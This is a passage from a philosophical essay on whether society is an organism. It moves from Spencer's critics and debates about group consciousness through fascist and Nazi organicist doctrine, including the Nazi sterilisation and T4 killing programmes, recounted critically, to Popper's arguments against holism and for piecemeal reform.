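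The Spectator's *Mr. Spencer on the Political Organism* (1875) found a flaw in that last comparison. Spencer had mentioned a gull whose gut grew a thicker lining when it had to grind harder food. The extra blood reached the gut without any order from the gull's brain. The reviewer objected that if a state should follow the gull's example, contracts ought to enforce themselves and the courts could close. He added that people do govern their stomachs indirectly, by choosing what to eat. A government might similarly let merchants set the price of gunpowder or arsenic while regulating how they sell it. Huxley replied that physiologists were finding more and more evidence that the brain and spinal cord control the blood vessels, whose work Spencer had compared to the distribution of goods.

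Many later critics, from Ward in 1898 to the historian John Burrow in 2000, repeated Huxley's objection. Elwick, in *Herbert Spencer and the Disunity of the Social Organism* (2003), argues that they misunderstood what Spencer meant by an organism. As a young man Spencer had studied invertebrates, some of which naturalists then regarded as colonies of smaller animals. A centipede has a separate nerve centre in each segment. A Portuguese man-of-war, one of Spencer's examples, is a group of polyps, each with a different function. On this model an organism is an assembly of parts that cooperate without central control. Huxley had studied the same sorts of animals and denied that any organism was built this way. His view prevailed, and Elwick thinks later readers used it against Spencer without noticing that it was one side of a dispute.

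Elwick clears Spencer of a simple blunder but leaves a problem. If comparing society to a centipede supports limited government and comparing it to a mammal supports strong government, we need a reason outside biology to choose the centipede. Worse, Spencer had said in 1860 that the most advanced societies resemble the most advanced organisms, which have large brains.

Huxley's objection, however, is about how much a government should do, so it does not affect the argument from feeling, which is about whom a government should serve. A government could run the schools, the drains and the railways entirely for the benefit of the people who use them.

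### What remains of the organism

A more basic objection is that Spencer destroys his own theory by admitting that a society cannot feel. An animal's parts serve the good of the whole animal. If a society has no good of its own because it cannot feel, it seems to lack the feature that made it worth comparing to an animal.

The economist J. E. Cairnes challenged Spencer's general theory in two articles in the *Fortnightly Review* in 1875. Cairnes thought that if societies develop by natural laws, political organisation must be superfluous and the efforts of private citizens unimportant. Spencer replied that people's political aspirations and charitable impulses are among the causes of each change, so the change would be different without them. He reprinted this reply in *Various Fragments* (1897). He deferred most of Cairnes's other objections to the volumes he was still writing.

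In the first of these volumes, Spencer calls the whole argument from feeling a digression. He says that societies and animals differ in the ends their organisation serves but not in the laws of that organisation. This is a fair defence of sociology, since a student of trade can learn something from how organs specialise whether or not the nation has feelings. But it concedes that we cannot infer a state's claims on its citizens from a body's claims on its parts, which is the inference most organicists wanted to draw.

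The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart thought that a word used in this way no longer served any purpose. *Studies in Hegelian Cosmology* (McTaggart, 1901) examines J. S. Mackenzie's definition of an organism, in which the relations of the parts are intrinsic, changes come about by internal adaptation, and the organism's end is an essential element in its own nature. McTaggart concentrates on the first and last of these conditions.

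Mackenzie showed that the relations between members of a society are intrinsic by pointing out that society shapes every side of a person's nature. McTaggart agrees but says that any two things in the universe are intrinsically related. On his view, no Englishman would be exactly as he is if there were one more herring in the Atlantic. The early Christian hermits thought society was an obstacle to holiness, but they could have accepted that it had shaped them. A meal, an ideal and a hatred all affect a man, though the meal is a means, the ideal an end and the hatred a hindrance, so society's effect on people does not show which of these it is.

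McTaggart's herring example is a little unfair to Mackenzie. A child who grows up without people will not learn to talk, but a missing fish will make no noticeable difference. McTaggart grants that some influences matter more than others, but insists that they differ only in degree. One might reasonably treat the influences that enable a person to have aims at all as different in kind. Still, McTaggart is right that Mackenzie has not shown that society is anyone's aim.

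On the last condition, Mackenzie says that society's purpose lies within it because that purpose is human well-being. McTaggart answers with the example of a school. A school exists for the good of the boys who make it up, but it does not follow that the school is an end in itself, because its purpose is their welfare throughout life, most of which they will spend elsewhere.

McTaggart proposes that we call something an organic unity only if it is "a unity which is the end of its parts", and he finds that no society on earth meets this test. He was a Hegelian and believed that our final end is a perfect society of perfect individuals, but one outside time. He sees no reason to think that sitting on a parish council with Smith will bring him closer to Smith in heaven than to Jones from the next parish. He regards existing societies as means, and thinks we should discard any of their arrangements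 when we find a better one. His definition is useful even to readers who do not share his view of heaven, because it requires organicists to say openly whether they think a society's members exist for its sake. Spencer called society an organism throughout his career, but he did not think its members existed for its sake, so he did not believe it was organic in McTaggart's sense.

### Whether a nation could be conscious

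Spencer's case against the priority of the whole still depends on his premise that a society feels nothing. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that many people are not justified in their confidence about this, though most would think the premise too obvious to need defending.

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), Schwitzgebel addresses materialists, who think that people consist entirely of matter and are conscious because of how that matter is organised. He first asks them to avoid prejudice about what conscious beings look like. He imagines squid-like aliens whose brains are spread through detachable limbs that signal to each other with light, and other aliens whose heads contain millions of insects where we have neurons. If these creatures talked, made plans and wrote poetry, a materialist would have little reason to deny that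 they were conscious, even though the parts of their brains can be physically separate in the first case and are themselves living animals in the second.

Schwitzgebel then points out how much the United States has in common with them. Its roughly 300 million people exchange enormous amounts of information through sight and speech. The country watches for threats and responds to them, regulates its own affairs, pursues goals over decades, and makes statements about itself. He argues that materialists usually cite features like these to explain why a rabbit or a human being is conscious. If they deny that the United States is conscious, they need to identify something important that it lacks.

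One proposal is that no conscious being can have conscious parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam adopted a rule of this sort for pain, partly to avoid saying that a swarm of bees might feel it. Such a rule would give Spencer his missing premise. But suppose that tiny conscious creatures settled in your brain and took over the work of some of its particles so exactly that you behaved as before. Under the rule, you would stop being conscious, although neither you nor your friends could detect any change. It is hard to see why the creatures' own consciousness should make that difference.

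A materialist can also deny that the likeness goes deep enough. When the United States announces that it regrets something, an official has written the sentence and other officials have approved it, and their thoughts fully explain the announcement. The country may process a great deal of information without organising it in the way that matters for experience. Nobody has established what that way is, so this reply justifies doubt that a nation is conscious more than Spencer's certainty that it is not. Schwitzgebel does not insist that the United States is conscious either. Someone who finds the idea absurd can treat his argument as a reason to doubt materialism or to distrust that reaction.

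The philosopher Christian List defends Spencer's side in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018). List accepts that courts, companies and states can be agents, with beliefs and goals that explain what they do, but he tentatively concludes that they do not have experiences. He relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts interact to carry information as a whole that they would not carry separately. Where systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. The regions of a person's brain interact constantly and intricately, while people in even a close-knit company exchange only a few words at a time, so the theory implies that the employees are conscious but the company is not.

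This supports Spencer's premise much better than his remarks about people moving from place to place. The theory is highly controversial, though, and List's conclusion depends on how people happen to be connected. If engineers linked human brains so tightly that the group became more integrated than any of its members, the theory would imply that the group was conscious and that the members no longer were. Spencer thought such a society impossible. List concludes that today's groups do not matter morally in the way that beings with experiences do. We may have good reasons to give a company legal rights, but only because of what those rights do for people.

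In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List applies his account of group agents to AI. He argues that companies and some AI systems both pursue goals without being human, and that both might bear responsibility and hold limited rights. He suggests that a conscious AI system might deserve a stronger moral status, but considers this very hypothetical. Christopher Register, in *Individuating Artificial Moral Patients* (2025), asks how we should count AI systems if they come to have interests of their own. Whether we may harm one AI instance to benefit another depends partly on whether they are the same individual, since a person may accept pain today for her own benefit tomorrow, but we usually may not hurt one person to benefit another.

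In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that if human minds could be copied as software, competition could favour groups of related copies whose members would readily let themselves be deleted for the group's shared aims. He calls such groups superorganisms because of this readiness, and his argument does not require the group to feel anything.

### Whether a feeling state would outrank its citizens

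When a soldier died in Plato's city, many citizens grieved, but the city itself did not. If the United States has experiences, contrary to List's view, the country could grieve in addition to its citizens. In *The Organic State*, Mure (1949) asks whether the state is an individual "more complete and of higher value" than its citizens. Completeness and value are separate questions, because a country could be a larger and more complicated subject than any citizen without mattering more.

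Even if a country were conscious, Spencer's comparison with animals could not show that it would matter more than its citizens. A man may have a rotten tooth pulled for his own good because the tooth has no feelings of its own, but citizens would still have feelings even if their country had them too. If the ability to feel is what gives a being a claim on us, a conscious United States would add one claimant to the hundreds of millions who already live there. We would have to consider its suffering alongside theirs, as we consider the suffering of a stranger or a horse.

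If a country could feel, its size would be poor evidence that its joys and sorrows were vastly greater than a person's, just as an elephant's size is poor evidence that its toothache is worse than a child's. Such intense feelings are still possible, and they would create a problem for anyone who thinks we should simply add up happiness. On that view, a single enormous pleasure felt by the country could justify a great deal of human misery. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the view.

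Even if the country had greater value than its citizens, that would not give it authority over them. A patient who will die without a kidney may have much more at stake than a healthy stranger with two, but he has no right to take one by force.

We would also struggle to find out what the country felt. A sick man can tell his doctor where it hurts, but any statement on behalf of the United States comes from people, and their own beliefs and interests can explain what they say. If a president announced that the nation longed for a war, citizens could not check, and they would have good reason to suspect that he wanted the war himself. Even a true report would not settle what they ought to do. If the country did enjoy wars in which its citizens died, they would be entitled to restrain it, as they would restrain a man who enjoyed the same thing.

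## How fascist states used the claim that the nation is an organism

Spencer called society an organism but denied that its members exist for its sake. Alfredo Rocco, Mussolini's Minister of Justice, insisted that they do, and thought it made no difference whether a society is an organism. Rocco (1925) gave his reasons in *The Political Doctrine of Fascism*, a speech given at Perugia. The University of Colorado's *Readings on Fascism and National Socialism* reprints the speech with a message from Mussolini, who endorses all of it and says that every Italian fascist should read it.

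### Rocco's nation of generations

Rocco thinks that liberals, democrats and socialists disagree only about methods. Liberals would leave people alone, democrats would let everyone govern, and socialists would take over production, but all of them want the state to serve the individuals now living. Rocco quotes Kant for the principle behind this, that a human being is an end and never a mere instrument. He then reverses the principle, and says that for fascism "society is the end, individuals the means".

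1. Human beings always live in particular societies, and each society is a fraction of the human species.
2. The species is an endless series of generations, not the people who happen to be alive. So a society is also a series of past, present and future generations.
3. The ends of this series differ from those of its living members and can conflict with them, as they do in war.
4. So society may use individuals as instruments, and sacrifice them if necessary.

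Rocco calls this view "organic", meaning only that a society has a life and purposes that outlast its members. He concludes from this that liberty is a concession the state grants so that people can develop in the state's interest. Businessmen may keep their economic freedom, in his view, because private ambition produces wealth efficiently, but the state can withdraw that freedom when it stops being useful.

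The third step is the weakest. A series of generations consists only of people. A farmer who plants oaks he will never fell is working for his grandchildren, and a soldier may die so that children not yet born will grow up free. These examples show that the living may owe a great deal to those who come later. A liberal can agree, since liberalism does not require him to ignore future people. Rocco needs an end that would be worth pursuing even if it benefited no member of any generation. He suggests preservation, expansion and improvement, but does not explain why a nation should expand if this never benefits anyone. If he answers that later generations will benefit, he is treating those people as ends.

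Even if the nation did have ends of its own, Rocco would still have to show that they outrank those of its members. He relies on the contrast between a lasting society and individuals he calls "ephemeral and infinitesimal". But a family feud can outlast everyone who takes part in it, and nobody thinks this makes the feud more important than the family.

Rocco also has to say who speaks for the generations. He thinks most people cannot put society's interests above their own, so he entrusts government to the few who can. Yet when he argues against socialism, he says that self-interest is the strongest motive for human activity. He gives no method for finding these few people, or for removing rulers who turn out to put their own interests first.

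### The Labour Charter

In April 1926 the regime passed a law on labour relations that Rocco had drafted. According to Pasetti, in *The Fascist Labour Charter and its transnational spread*, the law banned strikes and lockouts, set up labour courts, and recognised a single union and a single employers' association in each sector. A year later the regime issued the Labour Charter, *La Carta del lavoro* (1927), to state the principles behind this policy. The Charter's first article describes the Italian nation as an organism whose ends, life and means of action are superior to those of the individuals and groups in it, and as a moral, political and economic unity fully realised in the fascist state.

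The first article of Italy's Charter of Labour claims only that the nation is superior to individuals "per potenza e durata", in power and duration. Someone could accept that a nation has more power than one citizen and usually lasts longer without thinking that its good matters more than his. The second article names the well-being of individuals as one aim of production, beside the growth of national power. But it also describes work as a social duty and states that the state protects it only on that ground. The fourth article subordinates the opposed interests of workers and employers to the higher interests of production. The Charter thus treats the nation's superior power as if it made the nation's good matter more than the individual's.

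The plebeians had already walked out when Menenius told them his fable, and they returned only after gaining tribunes to protect them. Rocco's law, by contrast, banned Italian workers from striking. Under the Charter, employment offices had to let employers choose their workers, with preference given to members of the Fascist Party and its unions.

### Gentile's identity of citizen and state

In *Fascismo y filosofía del derecho*, Campione (2021) writes of the "two souls" of fascism and treats Rocco's authoritarian state separately from the philosopher Giovanni Gentile's totalitarian state. The separation is useful because Gentile and Rocco reached much the same conclusion from conflicting premises.

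In *The Philosophic Basis of Fascism*, Gentile criticises nationalists for treating the nation as a fact of nature that exists whatever its citizens do. Rocco's view of the nation as a fraction of a biological species looks very much like the view Gentile criticises. Gentile thinks that minds create a nation and never finish creating it.

1. The state is not a thing above its citizens. It exists only in their consciousness and will.
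2. People can be free only within a state, and a state means authority.
3. So the individual and the state are inseparable, and the state's will is the citizen's own.
4. So the state can have absolute authority without taking away anyone's freedom.

Gentile infers from the first step that fascism needs a party and propaganda to bring the masses to think and want what Mussolini does. He also calls the fascist state democratic, and the first step may seem to put citizens in charge, since the state would vanish if they stopped willing it. But if citizens already willed what the state wills, the party would not need to change what they think and want. Until the party succeeds in changing this, they are obeying somebody else's will.

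Gentile started from Mussolini's will and asked how to get citizens to share it. Bosanquet had a similar difficulty with people who did not yet want what he thought they really wanted, but he at least started from their own wants and asked what would make them consistent.

The claim that citizen and state are one gives no reason to prefer the state when they disagree. If the claim is true, their disagreement is as good a reason to correct the government as to correct the citizen. Gentile reports Mussolini's view that force and consent imply each other, but someone who signs a confession under threat can easily tell the two apart.

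Mussolini and Gentile (1932) turned this view into the best-known official statement of fascist ideas in *The Doctrine of Fascism*, an encyclopedia article published under Mussolini's name. They describe the state as absolute, and individuals and groups as only relative. Fascism, they write, is for the individual "only in so far as he coincides with the State". They deny that this reduces him, and compare him to a soldier who gains strength from the other men in his regiment. A soldier can do more in a regiment than alone, but a regiment also sacrifices its soldiers. Mussolini and Gentile add that the state leaves the individual enough room and removes only useless or harmful liberties, though the state decides which liberties those are.

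The article also rejects as "decrepit" the nationalist idea that nations produce states, and says instead that the state creates the nation by giving a people a will. Seven years earlier, Mussolini had endorsed Rocco's whole speech, although Rocco started from the nation as a natural group. Mussolini changed his premises but kept his conclusion, which suggests that neither argument was his reason for believing it.

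### Spann's pairs and ranks

The Austrian economist and sociologist Othmar Spann gave a more philosophical case for the priority of the whole, and fascists widely praised it. Winch (1967), in *Spann, Othmar (1878–1950)*, summarises his "universalism" as the view that wholes are logically prior to their parts and more real than them. Spann starts from the way people form each other's minds. A pupil takes on some of his teacher's qualities, and the teacher learns by teaching. Spann calls such a relation *Gezweiung*, and also finds it between a mother and her child, and between an artist and his public. He argues that these relations are possible only because institutions such as education, the family and art already exist, and concludes that the institutions are more real and more valuable than individuals.

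Spann is right that a pupil depends on other people for what is best in him. But a school can exist before any one pupil without existing before all pupils and teachers. Aristotle's argument has the same problem, since a city can do without any one citizen but not without all of them. Spann's claim about value is no stronger. He may well be right that we cannot understand teaching without some idea of perfect teaching. But a school comes closer to that ideal by teaching its pupils well, so the ideal gives us no reason to value the school above them.

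Spann also holds that every such relation has a leader and someone who is led, and concludes that those lower on the spiritual scale owe obedience to those above them. His examples are mothers and teachers, who do lead, but two friends can shape each other's minds just as deeply without either being in charge, and a good teacher leads a pupil so that he will eventually manage without her. Spann wanted the "mentally most highly developed individuals" from workers' and employers' unions to run each industry. Each estate, or organised branch of the economy, would own its property in common, and each industry would have its own courts.

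According to Wikipedia's *Othmar Spann*, Spann joined the Nazi Party around 1930, but after annexing Austria in 1938, the Nazis briefly imprisoned him and barred him from his university chair.

### A race with the state as its instrument

Mussolini and Gentile described the nation as a people with a shared history and will, "not as a race". The leading National Socialist writers thought it was a race above all, and ranked the state much lower. A wartime study by the US State Department quotes several of them. In a 1935 work on the party's legal position, Gottfried Neesse called the people a true organism that "has its cells in its individual members". He thought the state was only an organisation, with no life of its own. Alfred Rosenberg, the party's main racial theorist, called the state a means of preserving the people, and Hitler had written much the same in *Mein Kampf*.

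Liberals and Rosenberg both treat the state as a means, but liberals think it serves the people who live in it, while Rosenberg thinks it serves a people that includes the dead and the unborn and excludes some of the state's residents. Gentile's state tries to absorb everyone, starting with small children, and in principle anyone who comes to share its will can belong. Membership in Rosenberg's people depends on ancestry, which a person can't change by adopting new beliefs. The Nazi programme accordingly allowed only people of German blood to be members of the nation and stated that no Jew could be one, and the government based its citizenship law of September 1935 on this rule. The contrast with Italy did not last, since Mussolini's government passed its own antisemitic laws in 1938.

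The older comparisons depended on differences between the parts. Menenius's body needs both hands and a belly, and Aristotle objected to Plato that a city consists of different kinds of people. Neesse keeps the idea that different cells do different work, but says they form one body mainly because they share the same blood. Friedrich Alfred Beck, in a 1936 book on education, says that "the whole comes before the parts" and that every part is a small copy of the whole. If each member ought to carry the same inheritance, a person born different starts to look like a fault in the body.

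The constitutional lawyer Ernst Rudolf Huber argued in 1939 that the true will of such a people showed itself only in the Führer, not in votes, and that the Führer could therefore go against what individuals believed. In Huber's account, plebiscites existed so that people could show their support for something the Führer had already decided. Neesse thought that history would judge whether a leader had really embodied the people's will, but that does not help people who have to live under him in the meantime.

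### From the body of the people to the diseased part

A doctor normally treats a sick person for that person's sake. But if the real patient is the people as a whole, and individuals are its cells, then someone with a hereditary illness becomes the patient's disease rather than someone the doctor is trying to help. This is the most dangerous step that the comparison makes easy, and a reader can miss it because words such as "health" and "healing" stay the same but now refer to the people as a whole instead of the sick person.

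Franz Hamburger, a professor of medicine in Vienna, gave an address to German doctors in 1939 that is excerpted in the University of Colorado collection. He complained that the mentally ill lived in luxury while the health of the people was neglected, and he blamed liberalism for caring so much about the individual. He told his audience that doctors were now leaders of the people.

By then the government had been sterilising people for five years. The *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (German History in Documents and Images, 1933), dated 14 July 1933, covered people with schizophrenia, manic depression, hereditary epilepsy, blindness or deafness, and several other conditions, along with chronic alcoholics. A state physician or the head of a hospital, nursing home or prison could apply for a person's sterilisation, and a court of one judge and two physicians decided.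 If the court ordered the operation, doctors had to carry it out even against the person's will, and the authorities could use force.

The courts had about 400,000 people sterilised. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum identifies one of these people as Gerda D., a shopworker with a disputed diagnosis of schizophrenia. The authorities later forbade her to marry because she had been sterilised.

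The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Euthanasia Program and Aktion T4* describes how officials began to kill patients in 1939. In August the Interior Ministry ordered doctors, nurses and midwives to report children under three who showed signs of severe disability. From October the health authorities encouraged parents to send such children to special clinics, where the staff killed them by overdose or starvation. At least 10,000 children died in this way, some as old as seventeen.

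Hitler signed a secret authorisation for the doctors that autumn and backdated it to 1 September to make the killing look like a wartime measure. The planners then sent institutions for adults questionnaires that focused on whether each patient could work. Teams of three doctors used the forms to decide who would die. By the programme's own count, its staff killed 70,273 people in gas chambers at six sites between January 1940 and August 1941. Hitler ordered a halt that month after protests, including a sermon by Bishop Galen of Münster, but the killing of children continued, and in August 1942 medical staff resumed killing adults, this time by injection, overdose and starvation. The museum puts the total at about 250,000, and Yad Vashem gives estimates of about 200,000 and 275,000.

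The argument from diseased cells fails because a woman with epilepsy, unlike a cell, suffers from her illness and would like a doctor to relieve it. She would still be a patient, rather than a symptom of the nation's illness, even if her children were likely to inherit the condition.

Officials also used arguments that did not mention an organism. The 1933 law refers to the defects that future children might suffer. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Law Authorizes Sterilization for Prevention of Hereditary Diseases* reproduces a 1936 propaganda slide claiming that the 5.50 marks spent each day on one ill person could support a whole healthy family. Someone who cares only about individuals, and adds up their gains and losses, might find the slide persuasive. Rejecting the claim that the nation is an organism is therefore not enough to protect the patient, who also needs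 a rule against killing one person to save money for others.

### The limits that fascist writers removed

Earlier organicists had asked a great deal of citizens, but most accepted some limit on what the whole could do. Fascist writers rejected these limits, though they may have drawn on Hegel in other ways.

| Earlier limit | What fascist writers held |
|---|---|
| Kant and Hegel: members are ends as well as means. | Rocco: individuals are means. |
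| Hegel: citizens have duties only in proportion to their rights. | Rocco: individuals have rights only as far as the state's own rights imply them. |
| Aristotle: a city is happy only if at least some of its people are. | Neesse: the leader serves a mission, which comes before even the people's welfare. |
| John of Salisbury: subjects obey the prince only while he respects religion. | Gentile: the state gives up no ground to moral or religious principles. |
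| Bosanquet: force cannot make people act from good motives. | Mussolini and Gentile: the state's discipline should rule the inner person. |

The first limit, that members are also ends, mattered most. Rocco still wants the state to look after individuals, because their needs are usually the same as society's. But that reason may no longer hold when a person stops being useful, just as a carter may stop feeding a horse that goes lame. If members are also ends, the state owes something even to those who are of no use to it. The planners who asked whether a patient could work did not recognize that obligation.

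Neesse's position is odder than Rocco's. If the leader need not aim at the welfare of individuals, or even of the people as a whole, it is hard to see for whose sake he is acting. The reason for asking the parts of an organism to serve it is that an organism normally has a good of its own, but Neesse still demands this service after giving up that reason.

### Whether the doctrine caused the policy

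Historians disagree about how much of what the regimes did came from these ideas. Some have regarded Italy's corporate state as a façade for a dictatorship that shared power with the old economic elite. Elward, in a thesis at Central European University, replies that this view judges the system by its failures, and argues that fascist ideology shaped it. Pasetti calls the Labour Charter's picture of Italy an "ideological smokescreen" and notes that the charter had no legal force, but he takes the 1926 labour law seriously as a new model of authoritarian control.

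The fascists themselves said that they had acted before they had a doctrine. Mussolini recalled having none in mind when he founded the movement in 1919, and Rocco and Gentile said similar things. They admired action and may have exaggerated, but a doctrine adopted late can still affect later policy. Rocco announced in 1925 that the state should end class conflict by settling labour disputes itself, and the next year he wrote the law that gave it that role. These dates do not show whether he believed the theory and drew the law from it, or wanted the law and found a theory to suit it.

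In a larger debate, mostly about the murder of the Jews, "intentionalist" historians of Nazi Germany trace policy to Hitler's long-held aims, while "functionalists" stress rivalry between officials and the pressures of war. The killing of patients provides evidence for both sides. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum attributes the central programme to the belief that some lives were unworthy of life. But it thinks the SS had mainly economic and material motives in occupied Poland and the Soviet Union, where it shot or gassed patients and then used their hospitals as barracks and stores. The museum's *Final Solutions* adds that the Nazis took over arguments some doctors and jurists had made in the 1920s, and used the war as both pretext and cover.

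Sterilisation also had earlier supporters. Prussian officials had drafted a voluntary sterilisation law in 1932, and the Nazis added compulsion, as one would expect from people who thought the whole had authority over its members. But Indiana had passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907 without any doctrine that the state was an absolute. And although individuals were only means under Italy's official doctrine, Italy never had a programme for killing patients. So belief in the priority of the whole was neither necessary for such policies nor enough to produce them.

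The doctrine may still have made it easier for doctors to take part, since it held that the nation was a more important patient than the individual. It seems to have done less to persuade the public. The programme's staff deceived the families, sending each an urn of ashes from a common pile and a death certificate with a false date and an invented cause.

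## Popper's case against holism

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper (1945) traces the ideas behind fascism to Plato and Hegel. Popper, an Austrian philosopher of science who had moved to New Zealand, decided to write about these ideas in March 1938, on the day he heard that Germany had invaded Austria. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the book grew out of a chapter of *The Poverty of Historicism*, which he published as articles in 1944 and 1945, and he called the two works his "war effort".

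Popper uses "collectivism" to mean the demand that individuals serve the interests of some whole, such as a city, a tribe or a race. This demand combines the claims that the whole has priority over individuals in value and in authority. His two books contain four arguments against collectivism and holism, along with a history of how such ideas spread. Critics have undermined the history far more than the arguments.

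### Legs that want to be the brain

Popper distinguishes closed societies from open ones. In a closed society, such as an early Greek tribe, taboos determine everyone's place, and people see their customs as being as fixed as the seasons. In an open society, people make their own decisions and can criticise the laws. He concedes that a closed society is much like an organism, because kinship and shared dangers hold together people who live side by side. But many members of an open society try to rise by taking other people's places. In an organism, cells may compete for food, but a leg has no tendency to become a brain. He concludes that the analogy between an open society and an organism is false.

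This is a good objection to John of Salisbury, whose organs are mostly groups of people. He makes farmers the feet and judges the eyes, so a farmer's son who hopes to be a judge is trying to move from one organ to another. The objection is weaker against Hegel, whose organs are the powers of government. Two politicians can compete to run the treasury while the treasury and parliament keep their separate functions, and Hegel insisted that people should choose their own occupations. Spencer had also noticed that people move about while farms and factories stay where they are.

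Bodies are also less peaceful than Popper suggests, since a cancer spreads when some cells multiply at the expense of the rest. Horowitz and Schaefer, in *From collection to collective*, use evolutionary theory to defend the comparison between states and organisms. They rely on the Price equation, which can help to identify when a collection of individuals turns into a single organism. In a simple version for groups, the equation reads:

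average success × change in a trait's frequency = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

Covariance measures how much success and the trait vary together. Suppose eight of the ten people in an upper village help maintain a flood bank, but only two of the ten in a lower village do. Everyone's success is 10 points, plus half a point for each helper in their village, and helpers lose one point for the effort. Helpers score 13 and shirkers 14 in the upper village, while helpers score 10 and shirkers 11 in the lower one. Shirkers do better than helpers in both villages, but the upper village averages 13.2 and the lower one only 10.8. The covariance is 0.36 between the villages and −0.16 within them, and average success is 12. If people attract imitators in proportion to their success, the share of helpers rises from 50% to about 51.7%.

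If the villagers fined shirkers one point, the covariance within villages would rise from −0.16 to zero, and each village would be more like a body, which mostly prevents its cells from gaining at one another's expense. Popper was therefore right that competition inside a whole matters, but competition varies in degree, and some kinds matter more than others. A village can let people compete for the job of engineer while stopping them from profiting by neglecting the flood bank. A village that did this perfectly would be a distinct whole, but its success against its neighbours would not make it more important than the people living in it.

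Popper may have conceded too much about closed societies. People in a caste society may keep to their places because others would punish them for leaving. The lack of competition would then show how strong the taboos are, not that the people resemble organs. Popper himself says that slavery and class rule seem natural in such a society "at least to its ruling members".

Popper also claims that most attempts to apply the organic theory to modern societies are disguised propaganda for a return to tribal life. Spencer is an obvious exception, since he used the comparison to defend free trade, and a bad motive would not make an argument invalid anyway. *Popper's Ahistoricism* argues that Popper projected modern liberal and egalitarian ideals onto the ancient Greeks and idealised the democrats of Athens, his favourite open society. Even if he did, his argument requires only that the members of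 some society compete for social positions, as they do in most modern societies.

Popper admits that openness has a drawback. He imagines a society in which people do all their business by typed letter and travel alone in closed cars, and he thinks modern life is uncomfortably close to this. Many people have few intimate contacts and are unhappy as a result, because human beings still have the social needs they had in the tribe. He calls this unhappiness the strain of civilisation, and thinks Plato identified it correctly but proposed the wrong remedy. Here he comes close to accepting the claim of dependence. He adds that people in an open society have the considerable compensation of choosing their friends, rather than being limited to the companions they were born among.

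### Dickens and Mrs Jellyby

People who put the community first often accuse their opponents of selfishness. Popper replies that this accusation confuses two separate oppositions, between individualism and collectivism and between egoism and altruism. Individualism and collectivism can each be combined with either egoism or altruism.

| | Altruist | Egoist |
|---|---|---|
| **Individualist** | Dickens, who hated selfishness and cared passionately about particular people | Thrasymachus in the *Republic*, who says that justice is whatever benefits the stronger |
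| **Collectivist** | A soldier who dies for the glory of his regiment | A nobleman who puts his class above everyone in it because he enjoys its privileges |

Popper himself uses Dickens as an example and mentions Mrs Jellyby in *Bleak House*, who is so busy with a distant public cause that she neglects her children. Dickens disliked her kind of altruism because she directed it at an anonymous group instead of the people in front of her.

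Popper's example of collectivist egoism is the selfishness of a class or other group, which does not quite fit the table. A trade unionist who ruins himself in a strike is generous to his union, even if the union is being greedy at the expense of other workers. To show that a collectivist can himself be selfish, we need someone like the nobleman. Such people exist, so the two oppositions are independent, as Popper says.

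This deprives collectivists of a very effective appeal. A woman who spends her evenings nursing a sick neighbour is plainly not selfish, even if she refuses to have a fourth child to raise the nation's birth rate. Still, the table does not show that collectivism is false, because a collectivist could agree that Dickens was unselfish but maintain that he cared about the wrong things.

It is less clear that Plato confused the two oppositions. Popper quotes a line from Plato's late dialogue the *Laws*, which says that the part exists for the sake of the whole. The speaker is addressing a young man who doubts that the gods care about human affairs. By "the whole" he means the universe, and he adds that what is best for it is best for the young man too. Popper also quotes a passage that forbids anyone ever to be without a leader. This passage is mainly about soldiers, as Ronald Levinson complained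 in *In Defense of Plato* (1953), though Popper points out that Plato wants people to practise this discipline in peacetime and from childhood.

Another passage supports Popper better. The lawgiver in the *Laws* tells a dying man that he may not leave his property to whomever he likes, and says he is right to rank the individual's interests below those of the whole city. This comes close to saying plainly that the city matters more than the individual, but the lawgiver does not call everyone who disagrees selfish. In the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates says that a true doctor seeks his patient's good and not his own, which is altruism towards an individual. Popper himself finds an altruistic and individualistic teaching in Plato's *Gorgias*, although he credits it to the real Socrates.

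Some of Plato's admirers confuse individualism with selfishness more than Plato did. In the *Laws*, Plato praises a city that has done everything possible to abolish what is private, so that even people's eyes and hands seem to belong to the community. The commentator E. B. England called this passage "a vigorous denunciation of selfishness". But someone who wants to keep her own eyes and hands may intend to use them for other people.

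### Two meanings of "whole"

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper agrees with holists that a group is more than the sum of its members, but he thinks the point almost trivial. Even three apples on a plate are more than a sum, because we cannot work out from their number whether the biggest lies between the other two.

Popper thinks that holists go wrong by using "whole" in two senses. It can mean the structure that makes a thing organised rather than a heap. A melody, for example, keeps its structure when played in another key. Such structures can be studied, as psychologists of perception have shown. But "whole" can also mean all of a thing's properties, including every relation between its parts. Nobody can study a whole in this sense, because any description covers only some of a thing's properties. A doctor's notes record a patient's pulse but not the number of hairs on his head. A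 complete description of a society would be even harder to produce, since it would also have to cover the work of describing it.

Popper argues that nobody can control the whole of a society. That whole includes every relation between its members, such as the one between a mother and her child. If the state appoints a welfare officer to supervise them, it creates new relations between the officer and each of them, and somebody would have to control those too. Complete control is therefore impossible in principle, however many officers the state employs.

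He recommends piecemeal reform instead.

1. Reformers can attend to only some aspects of a society at a time.
2. So their reforms will have consequences they did not expect.
3. They can learn from these consequences only if they can tell which change produced which result.
4. So they should change a few things at once, compare the results with what they expected, and be ready to correct their mistakes.

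Suppose a health ministry changes how it pays doctors, trains nurses and funds hospitals, all in the same year, and waiting lists grow. The ministry will have little idea which change to reverse. If it had begun by changing only doctors' pay in one region, it would have a much better chance of finding out whether that change made waiting lists grow.

The impossibility of planning everything does not show that reformers should avoid large changes. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967, and could hardly have made the change one street at a time. Popper can accept this example because he says the difference between piecemeal and utopian reform lies less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises. The Swedes changed one rule after years of preparation, and they could count the accidents afterwards. His case for piecemeal reform therefore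 depends much more on how people learn from mistakes than on the two meanings of "whole".

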